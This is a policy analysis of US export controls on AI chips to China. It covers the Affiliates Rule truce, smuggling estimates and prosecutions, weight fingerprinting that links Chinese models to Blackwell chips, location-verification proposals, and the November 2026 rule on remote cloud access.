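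The rule quickly affected an ally. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to a Chinese company on the Entity List. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block Nexperia's major decisions. Beijing then put pressure on the Dutch by stopping exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China, without using rare earths. Carmakers warned that they might have to halt production, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

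Trump and Xi settled the larger dispute in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. Washington agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule and Beijing its export restrictions on rare earths, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The Bureau's notice in the Federal Register paused the rule until 9 November 2026 and set it to return automatically the next day. The Bureau estimated that the pause would reduce licence applications by only 245 in a year. That probably understates the effect of the pause, because many suppliers would stop selling to a covered company rather than apply for a licence they expected the Bureau to refuse.

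The rule did not return. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the Busan deal to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026), and both then extended their suspensions. Beijing also extended its suspension of measures against particular American companies, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. The table shows where the main measures stood at the start of December.

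| Measure | Government | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | US | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Broader rare-earth rules of October 2025 | China | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Export ban on 16 US entities | China | Paused for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | China | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | China | In force |
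| Ban on supplying the US military with dual-use goods | China | In force |

The 19 November summit in Shenzhen changed none of this. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that China's account of the meeting did not mention rare earths, chip controls or the truce, and that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the 2025 trade war. Five days after the summit, Beijing extended the pause on its minerals ban, which would otherwise have expired that week. The next day, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China.

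China benefits from the truce beyond the pauses themselves. Washington has suspended the entire Affiliates Rule, but Beijing has kept its licensing system for seven rare earths and can slow shipments without announcing a new policy. Because the pauses last only a couple of months, American officials also have to consider the next deadline whenever they weigh a new chip rule.

Beijing can't stop every new control, though. The Commerce Department announced its limits on remote access three days before the summit. China's commerce ministry said they violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but then extended the minerals pause. One explanation is that Beijing minded losing access to Nvidia's chips less than it claimed. Kyle Chan of Brookings says the more influential officials in Beijing want to wean China off Nvidia altogether. Those officials would probably care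 much more about losing ASML's machines and servicing. Beijing's mild reaction in November is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to the MATCH Act.

### The dispute inside the Trump administration

For much of 2026, American officials who wanted tighter enforcement of the controls disagreed with the department in charge of it. Their main dispute was over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips, and says it takes its legal obligations seriously.

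According to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, in May, in August and on 5 November Trump approved action against suspected diversion, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, resisted. Their account of the November meetings rests on six unnamed sources. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, pressed Lutnick in the Situation Room, though the Commerce Department denies that Bessent confronted him. The officials then took the question to Trump, and Lutnick warned that restrictions would start a trade war with China. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who supported the restrictions, and told the group to go ahead. Lutnick then offered to "develop some options". On the same day, the Bureau issued the rule that kept the Affiliates Rule on hold.

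Bessent made the dispute public a week later. In a CNBC interview reported in Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), he said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that "Commerce has the pen". On 16 November Commerce published the remote-access rule and said in the text that it was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire said the wording suggested the department had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, 2026).

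Hours after the rule came out, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides". If the Axios account is right, he had already approved the policy three times, so his remark gave officials who opposed it a reason to keep arguing. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*, he also said he would not fire Lutnick, who he thought might have delayed the Megaspeed listing to avoid a "blow-up with China".

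The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed and six affiliates about six months after Trump first approved action, but it left out a designation, known as Footnote 4, that extends US authority to more of the foreign-made goods a listed company might buy. McGuire claimed that the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that the gap affects only weaker chips, because a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced accelerators wherever they are made. This explanation fits the rules better than McGuire's, but the omission still matters because a company that can't buy the best chips may want many weaker ones.

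Members of Congress have pushed the other way. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, demanded that Lutnick preserve records of his decisions on Nvidia exports, and Republican Senator John Kennedy called on him to testify. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

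### How the two conditions could fail

The existing allied limits look fairly secure. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and its dispute with Washington is about extending the controls to older machines and servicing. The allies are more likely to refuse further controls than to lift the existing ones. If they refuse, China would keep buying immersion machines, and the existing limits would gradually matter less.

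A sudden allied break with the controls would probably require pressure from both Washington and Beijing. If Washington imposed the MATCH Act and Beijing answered by cutting off rare earths to Europe, Dutch ministers might question why Europe should suffer for an American policy. Japan may already be under similar pressure. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* briefly mentions Chinese rare-earth restrictions on Japan. Even if a Dutch government allowed EUV sales, Chinese factories would need years to install the machines and learn to use them, so Washington would have time to respond.

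Washington's resolve could fail much faster. The H200-class chips that the Commerce Department had approved for China by May 2026 would supply roughly 1 to 1.5 times the compute of all the accelerators Huawei seems likely to make this year. Most of them stayed out of China because Beijing refused them. A million Blackwell B300s would supply 3.4 million H100 equivalents, more than Aqib Zakaria's rough estimate of China's domestic and rented compute combined. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has talked about selling China Blackwell chips in two or three years. Nvidia would have newer chips by then, but Huawei's own schedule suggests the B300 would still be about as good as anything Huawei could make.

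The resolve condition has already failed in part. The AI Diffusion Rule, the Affiliates Rule and the action against Megaspeed all show that a trade negotiation or one reluctant department can put a control on hold. The ban on the best chips still holds. Washington has never licensed Blackwell or Rubin chips for China, and November's rules were stricter than anything the administration had done in the previous year.

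Trump would find it harder to trade the controls away if Congress put them into law. But a law would not make the Commerce Department enforce them, and it could make the alliance condition harder to meet if it included the MATCH Act. The Affiliates Rule is due to return after 10 January 2027 unless the Bureau extends the pause again. By then a new Congress will be in office, and Democrats are already signalling that they will press for stricter chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

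## How many restricted chips reach China through smuggling

Some chips that Washington has never licensed for China are running there because smugglers brought them in. The tracking condition fails if smuggled chips make up a large part of China's compute. They probably made up about a third at the end of 2025, though the estimates are very uncertain.

### Estimating a hidden trade

Evidence of smuggling comes from chips that go missing on their way to lawful buyers and from dealers who offer restricted chips for sale in China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, mostly uses the evidence from dealers. It estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 per cent range from 20,000 to 800,000, by multiplying a range for the number of dealers by a range for how many chips each might sell in a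 year. It puts the smuggled share of China's compute for training AI at 10 per cent, with a possible range of 1 to 40 per cent. These estimates are out of date because smugglers have since moved on to Blackwell chips, each equivalent to two to three H100s.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) examines smuggling from both the exporting and receiving ends. On the exporting end, the cases Epoch found in indictments and investigative reporting from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that compute. One involves servers allegedly diverted by employees of the American company Supermicro, and the other involves chips that seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Washington blacklisted in November 2026.

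Epoch lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central estimate is that known cases make up a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China. After Epoch's 80 per cent allowance for accurate reporting, that leaves about 153,000 H100 equivalents. If the detection rate is 25 per cent, the total is about 610,000. At 80 per cent it is 190,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Epoch's own range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty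 comes from the detection rate, which Epoch had to base on rates for other crimes.

To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch followed CNAS. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median was 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export end. Epoch's combined estimate is about 660,000.

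The table shows the published estimates in thousands of H100 equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The ChinaTalk figures are Aqib Zakaria's.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103 (13–599) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took several of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the other two estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

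Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100 equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up 19 per cent of its compute at the low end of Epoch's range, 35 per cent at the median and 57 per cent at the high end. Even 19 per cent is hard to call minor. But the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, so smuggling has made a big difference to China without bringing it close to the United States. Amodei argued that the controls could survive leaks of tens of thousands of chips if they stopped leaks of millions, but the median estimate is well above tens of thousands and uncomfortably close to millions.

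These totals cover only chips that physically entered China, so they leave out the ones that Chinese companies rent abroad.

According to an Indian Express report relayed by Outlook India, Epoch found in September 2026 that trade figures were consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of advanced chips into China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. The finding is tentative because trade figures don't show why goods crossed a border. At roughly $35,000 for an H100 in a server, $3 billion would buy about 85,000 of them. At the lower price per unit of compute that Epoch uses for the Supermicro servers, many of which held Blackwell chips, it would buy about 170,000 H100 equivalents. Adding either number to the 660,000 could count the same chips twice, because the dates overlap and several of the cases Epoch had already counted ran through Malaysia.

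Researchers can document far less smuggling than they estimate takes place. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of Epoch's figure for Malaysia alone. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, so its total is a minimum. It gets most of its money from the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, but the shipping records it relies on don't depend on who pays for the research.

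### What prosecutors allege

The largest criminal case is against three people connected with Supermicro. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, along with a sales manager and a contractor. They allege that Liaw and the sales manager directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China, according to the Associated Press's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports. The sales manager was a fugitive at the time of the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which said the alleged conduct broke its policies.

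Epoch's total depends heavily on how one reads this indictment. At Epoch's prices, $510 million buys about 29,000 H100 equivalents, but Epoch lists 141,000 for the case because the indictment also claims that most of the servers went to China. If a court accepted only the $510 million, the total for all the known cases would fall from 282,000 to about 170,000.

On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment over servers that prosecutors say he sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment says that Earthmade received more than $176 million from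 two Malaysian companies in 2024, and it cites an order for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million. With eight chips to a server, that is the $35,000 per H100 used above. At that price, the whole $300 million would have bought about 8,500 H100s, or 1.3 per cent of Epoch's median, so dozens of operations this size could have gone undetected and the total would still be consistent with the estimates.

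Most other cases are smaller. In Florida, prosecutors told a court that 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips had reached China and that officers had stopped two more attempts. In Georgia, three people allegedly tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips, according to The Daily Signal. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that authorities seized more than $50 million worth of processors in a Texas operation. By mid-November 2026, US authorities had charged 17 people in six investigations.

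Other governments have begun to act too. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. Its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October. They link both seizures to one suspected syndicate. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the syndicate's losses at more than $25 million over at least five cases. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in September over exports of B300 chips.

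The Texan and Malaysian seizures together were worth about $75 million, or 2.5 per cent of what Epoch thinks may have passed through Malaysia in 15 months. The periods differ, so the comparison is loose, but officers evidently stop only a small part of the trade at the border. Investigators usually work out what happened from payment and shipping records, long after the chips have gone. A conviction can still deter other smugglers, and Nvidia says it gives diverted systems no service or support, but neither recovers the chips.

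### Megaspeed

Megaspeed may prove to be the second-largest smuggling case, or it may only have kept poor records. The US Commerce Department noticed what it called suspicious activity in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed that June. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over, and on 17 November 2026 the two departments publicly confirmed a criminal investigation. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) quotes their promise to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", without saying that any did. The Commerce Department's filing blacklisting Megaspeed, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), likewise cites only a "significant risk" that the listed companies are or will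 become involved in diversion.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, reported in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of violations. Nvidia has also said it investigated the diversion claims and "debunked" them. Both statements are hard to reconcile with an open criminal investigation and with Nvidia's "no sell" decision. Yet inspectors may well have found nothing conclusive, since the authorities have announced no charges against the company after two years of work.

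Journalists have published three sets of figures for Megaspeed, and they measure different things:

- Bloomberg reported imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, and found that Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch uses the difference, 50,000 chips or about 111,000 H100 equivalents.
- The Wall Street Journal found orders worth nearly $12 billion, placed on behalf of Chinese companies between March 2024 and June 2025. The documents don't show how many of those chips suppliers delivered.
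- The Information alleged that a network including Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China since 2023. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*.

The Information's figure probably overstates smuggling. The breakdown in Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang to move 240,000 Nvidia* appears to include all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's imports, although Nvidia found most of those chips in data centres outside China. Bloomberg's difference of 50,000 is the most useful number, but chips that Nvidia didn't find could also have been in storage or at sites it didn't visit.

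The best physical evidence of Blackwell chips in China comes from a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, published in The Straits Times, describes loan documents in which a Chinese firm offered a GB300 rack at the site as collateral. The rack holds 72 chips and weighs about a tonne and a half, and Jensen Huang once said racks of this kind were too big to smuggle. Its serial number led to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, which traced it to a Malaysian customer that received it in late 2025. Gigabyte did not name the customer, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed moved the rack.

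Epoch's figures imply that a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so one rack adds about 180 H100 equivalents and hardly changes the estimates. The rack and the Malaysian seizures of 2026 show that smuggling continued after the period covered by most of the US indictments, but not how large the trade was in 2026. Epoch's total stops at the end of 2025, and Epoch left open whether smuggling would rise or fall after the authorities broke up several large operations.

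### What a model's weights reveal about its chips

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI of obtaining servers with GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand, possibly to train its models. US officials published no technical evidence for claims of this kind. Four months later a research group led by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, published such evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

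The method relies on the random values that a program assigns to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, before training begins. The program calculates these values from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. An Nvidia chip divides this work among its processor cores, and the number of cores affects where each value ends up. Hopper chips have 132 cores, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, so the same seed gives a different arrangement on each of these three groups.

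Training then changes the weights, but a faint trace of the starting values survives. Many Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so DePue's team could look for that trace:

1. They took the published weights of a model.
2. They generated the starting weights that a given seed would have produced on a chip with a given number of cores.
3. They measured how closely the two sets resembled each other.
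4. They repeated this for other seeds and layouts, about 6 trillion combinations in all.

With 6 trillion attempts, some combinations will match well by luck. The study measures each match in sigma, the number of standard deviations above the average for random matches. The best of N random matches should reach about √(2 ln N) sigma, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion, and the study allows for about 8. For the six models that matched Blackwell, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

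Such scores are possible even when very little of the starting values remains, because a model has so many weights. Across n weights, a correlation of r is about r√n sigma above chance, so a correlation of 1 per cent over 100 million weights would score about 100.

Luck is not a plausible explanation, then, but a mistake in the method could be. The team tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. That record alone is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 per cent, since 0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05. The team also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips for two of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The only other hardware it could think of that would leave the same trace is a specially configured AMD chip, which the United States also restricts. It ruled that chip out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and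 considers it very unlikely for the rest.

DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group released the six models between April and November 2026. Each company's earlier models match Hopper. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be a further-trained copy of it, so there may have been only five separate training runs. The newest models that the team could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper. The team found no Nvidia trace in the weights Meituan has released, which fits Meituan's claim that it trained LongCat-2.0 on other chips.

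The trace shows only which kind of chip set the starting weights. A laboratory could in principle set them on one machine and train on others, though it would have little reason to. The trace also doesn't show where the chips were or how the laboratory got access to them, and Chinese companies could lawfully rent Blackwell chips abroad. The study therefore supports the claim that Moonshot used such chips but doesn't establish whether anyone smuggled them. It is equally consistent with Kratsios' allegation about servers that Moonshot obtained and the one about Thailand. Because the weights are public, other researchers could strengthen the result by repeating the test.

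DePue's team also estimated the size of each training run from the model's size and the amount of data. Most needed between 500 and 3,000 Blackwell chips for two or three months. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek's older V3, and DeepSeek has said it used 2,048. On the team's best estimates, all five runs would have taken about 6,600 to 9,250 chips, equivalent to roughly 16,500 to 23,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of what Epoch thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

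If these estimates are right, better enforcement could greatly reduce China's total compute without stopping a laboratory from training any particular model. The team's best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 chips, and even 8,000, the top of its range, would fill only about 111 racks. If enforcement stopped nine-tenths of the smuggling, the remaining chips would still be more than enough to train such a model, provided one laboratory got them all.

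### Checking where a chip is

Gigabyte says it had every export permit it needed for the rack in Shanghai, and that the buyer had signed an agreement not to divert it. Those documents did not help after the rack shipped. The Chip Security Act, now in the draft defence bill, is meant to fix this by requiring chips to report their location.

Nvidia already offers software for managing large numbers of chips, which it can adapt to detect smuggling. But the data centre's operator installs the software and can remove it, as *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out. Removal matters less if Nvidia makes the software a condition of sale, because a chip that stops reporting then draws attention to its owner. Nvidia would still have to decide what to do about customers whose chips stopped reporting, many of whom would have innocent explanations.

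Timing a chip's signed replies to a trusted server is harder to switch off without anyone noticing. But ordinary networks delay some replies more than others, so the checker has to accept slow ones too, and this makes the location vague. Rajaraman and colleagues give the margin of error as

d = c × (T − T_min) / 2

where c is the speed of light in optical fibre (about 200,000 kilometres a second), T is the slowest reply that the checker accepts and T_min is the fastest that an honest chip gives. On ordinary 5G mobile networks, their simulation puts the difference at 39 milliseconds, which makes the margin about 3,900 kilometres. Kuala Lumpur is about 3,750 kilometres from Shanghai. (The formula is pessimistic, because it assumes that every distant reply is as fast as the fastest honest one. In the simulation, the check on ordinary 5G rejected every reply from 2,000 kilometres further away.)

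The proposal uses a low-latency form of 5G, which reduces the difference to 2.6 milliseconds and the margin to 260 kilometres. That would be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. Each chip would need a radio, an encryption unit and a lock inside its package, and would work only while it kept passing the check. Each data centre would need a private 5G cell run by a licensed operator. The design is meant to serve hundreds or thousands of chips per cell, but so far it has only been simulated with one.

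The check would also produce false alarms. It would wrongly reject about one honest reply in a thousand, and the chip would pause until it passed again. The checker would flag a chip only after nine failures in a thousand attempts, which would happen to an honest chip about once in a million runs of a thousand. With several million chips in the scheme, a few would be falsely flagged each time every chip completed a thousand checks. This is manageable if a flag leads to an inspection, but serious if it shuts down part of a data centre.

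New hardware can't help with chips that Nvidia has already sold, which will stay useful for years. The best tool for those chips is probably a good list of buyers. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that chipmakers verify who receives their products and that Washington coordinate with Southeast Asian governments. On 30 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Sharing this information would cost far less than putting a radio in every chip, and Malaysian inspectors could start with the customer that received Gigabyte's rack.

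## Whether rented computing power can be watched and refused

A location tracker could confirm that a chip was still in Malaysia, but it couldn't show that a laboratory in Beijing was training a model on it. The company that runs the data centre is better placed to find that out. Cloud oversight depends on how much these companies can learn about their customers, and on whether they will turn away the ones that US rules bar.

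### What a cloud provider can see

Lennart Heim and colleagues made the general case for using providers as supervisors in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They proposed that providers protect AI systems from theft, keep records for governments, verify what customers do, and act against customers who break the rules.

Cloud providers know how many chips a customer rents, of what type, for how long, and who pays, because they need this information to run their business and send bills. They can also measure how hard the chips are working and how much data passes between them. Training a large model keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, constantly exchanging data. The chips behind a chatbot work in smaller groups and are busiest when its users are awake. A provider can therefore notice a big training run without opening the customer's files.

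Providers know much less about what a model is for. They generally say they don't monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). It can also be hard to tell who the customer is, because the company that signs the contract may be a shell for another one, and a virtual private network hides where its engineers are. Providers also can't see what a customer rents elsewhere.

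The US government learns most from American providers, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect information from them about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies have preferred to rent in third countries, where the US government has less legal and practical ability to watch them.

### How renting became the main lawful route

The Bureau of Industry and Security used to say that selling computing time was outside its rules, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Chinese companies took advantage of this early on. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

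The October 2023 licence requirement covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't specify whether a Malaysian company that bought chips to rent to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company. The industry assumed it wasn't. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies, as The National Law Review points out.

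The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have addressed renting indirectly, by limiting large data centres. In most countries, a customer could have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. An operator that wanted far more would have needed an authorisation with security conditions. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, so a foreign data centre that trained such a model for a Chinese customer would have needed a licence to hand over its weights.

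In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and offered no replacement. Some exporters then wondered whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that the requirement still stood and applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operated. However, genuine data-centre operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance therefore couldn't buy Blackwell chips without a licence, but ByteDance could apparently rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

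By then Chinese companies were renting large amounts of computing power abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years.

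Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent are rough. Zakaria put it at almost a million H100 equivalents, and ChinaTalk put it at two-fifths of China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that the share could be about a third by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. If these figures are even roughly right, Chinese companies have obtained at least as much compute by renting as by smuggling, and almost all of the renting was lawful.

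### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau's new rule attaches the licence requirement to the chip rather than to the rental. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre abroad that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The companies are those headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. In H100s, the limit is

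12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre needs fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. It would cross it with 334 B200s or four GB300 racks, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer import each year.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the limit applies to the total these companies can use at one data centre, so five Chinese customers with 200 H100s each would together exceed it. The Bureau also adds up "linked" data centres, which share work and resources as a single system, even if their only link is digital. Renting through an intermediary doesn't get around the restriction either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company on the rented chips.

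The requirement also applies to chips already installed. If a Malaysian operator later takes on enough Chinese customers to pass the limit, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs permission. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau will consider applications case by case and is taking public comments until 19 January.

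Chip sellers must now obtain a data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and be ready to give those checks to the Bureau. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. This is a sensible way to discourage sellers from staying ignorant, although it doesn't protect a seller or a data centre from a customer that lies well.

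The Bureau exempted data centres that give these companies access only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. The seller must report the arrangement. The exemption excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. The exemption should cover part of ByteDance's business, but someone has to check that the chips ranking its videos aren't also used to train language models. The data centre's operator could tell from the pattern of use, if it were willing to monitor its customers more closely than most providers say they do.

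Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the final user is, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there too high. Sales to buyers with an American parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports listing the buyer, its ultimate parent, the product and the quantity, according to the National Law Review (2026). Microsoft could therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but would still need one before renting more than 12,000,000 TPP of them to ByteDance.

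The Bureau also reinterpreted the 2023 rule. It now says that chips were always "for" a Chinese company if the company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and that anyone who broke the rule under this reading should report themselves. This older test has no minimum size, so a data centre with 100 H100s would need a licence for them if a Chinese customer used 60.

The table shows how the rules now apply to a Chinese company that wants Blackwell chips.

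| Route | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Import into China | Licence needed, normally refused | Same |
| Purchase by a subsidiary abroad | Licence needed, normally refused | Same |
| Renting abroad, above the limit or as main user | Allowed in practice | Licence needed |
| Renting abroad, below the limit and not as main user | Allowed in practice | Allowed |
| Renting in the United States | Allowed | Allowed |

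The last row is there because the Bureau controls exports, and a chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported. If Chinese companies moved their rentals there, as McGuire expects, Washington might not lose much, because American intelligence agencies can see more in Virginia than in Malaysia, though the laboratories would still get their compute.

### Authority over a service

Congress gave the Bureau power over goods, software and technology that leave the country, and it is doubtful whether computing time is any of these. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The Senate still hasn't passed the bill. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief supporting the bill, is also based on the view that existing controls don't clearly cover remotely rented compute.

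The Bureau's best answer is that it still regulates only chips. It has long been able to attach conditions to an export, including on what the buyer does next, and refusing to ship chips to a data centre that will serve ByteDance modestly extends that power. This argument is strong for new shipments but weaker for chips that a Malaysian company lawfully bought in 2024 and has not moved since, because the Bureau has to treat a new rental contract as a "transfer" of the chip. The legal basis for the 90-day deadline is weaker still. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau doesn't identify which legal prohibition the required licence would lift, and operators who miss the deadline face only "future export restrictions".

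The reinterpretation of the 2023 rule may be the most vulnerable part. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past deals "contestable", and companies can fairly say they relied on its earlier advice. They may struggle in court, though, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Few operators will want to sue the agency that decides whether they get their next chips. The legal doubt matters more if a later administration wants an excuse to stop enforcing the rule, and passing the bill would remove that excuse.

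### Staying under the limit

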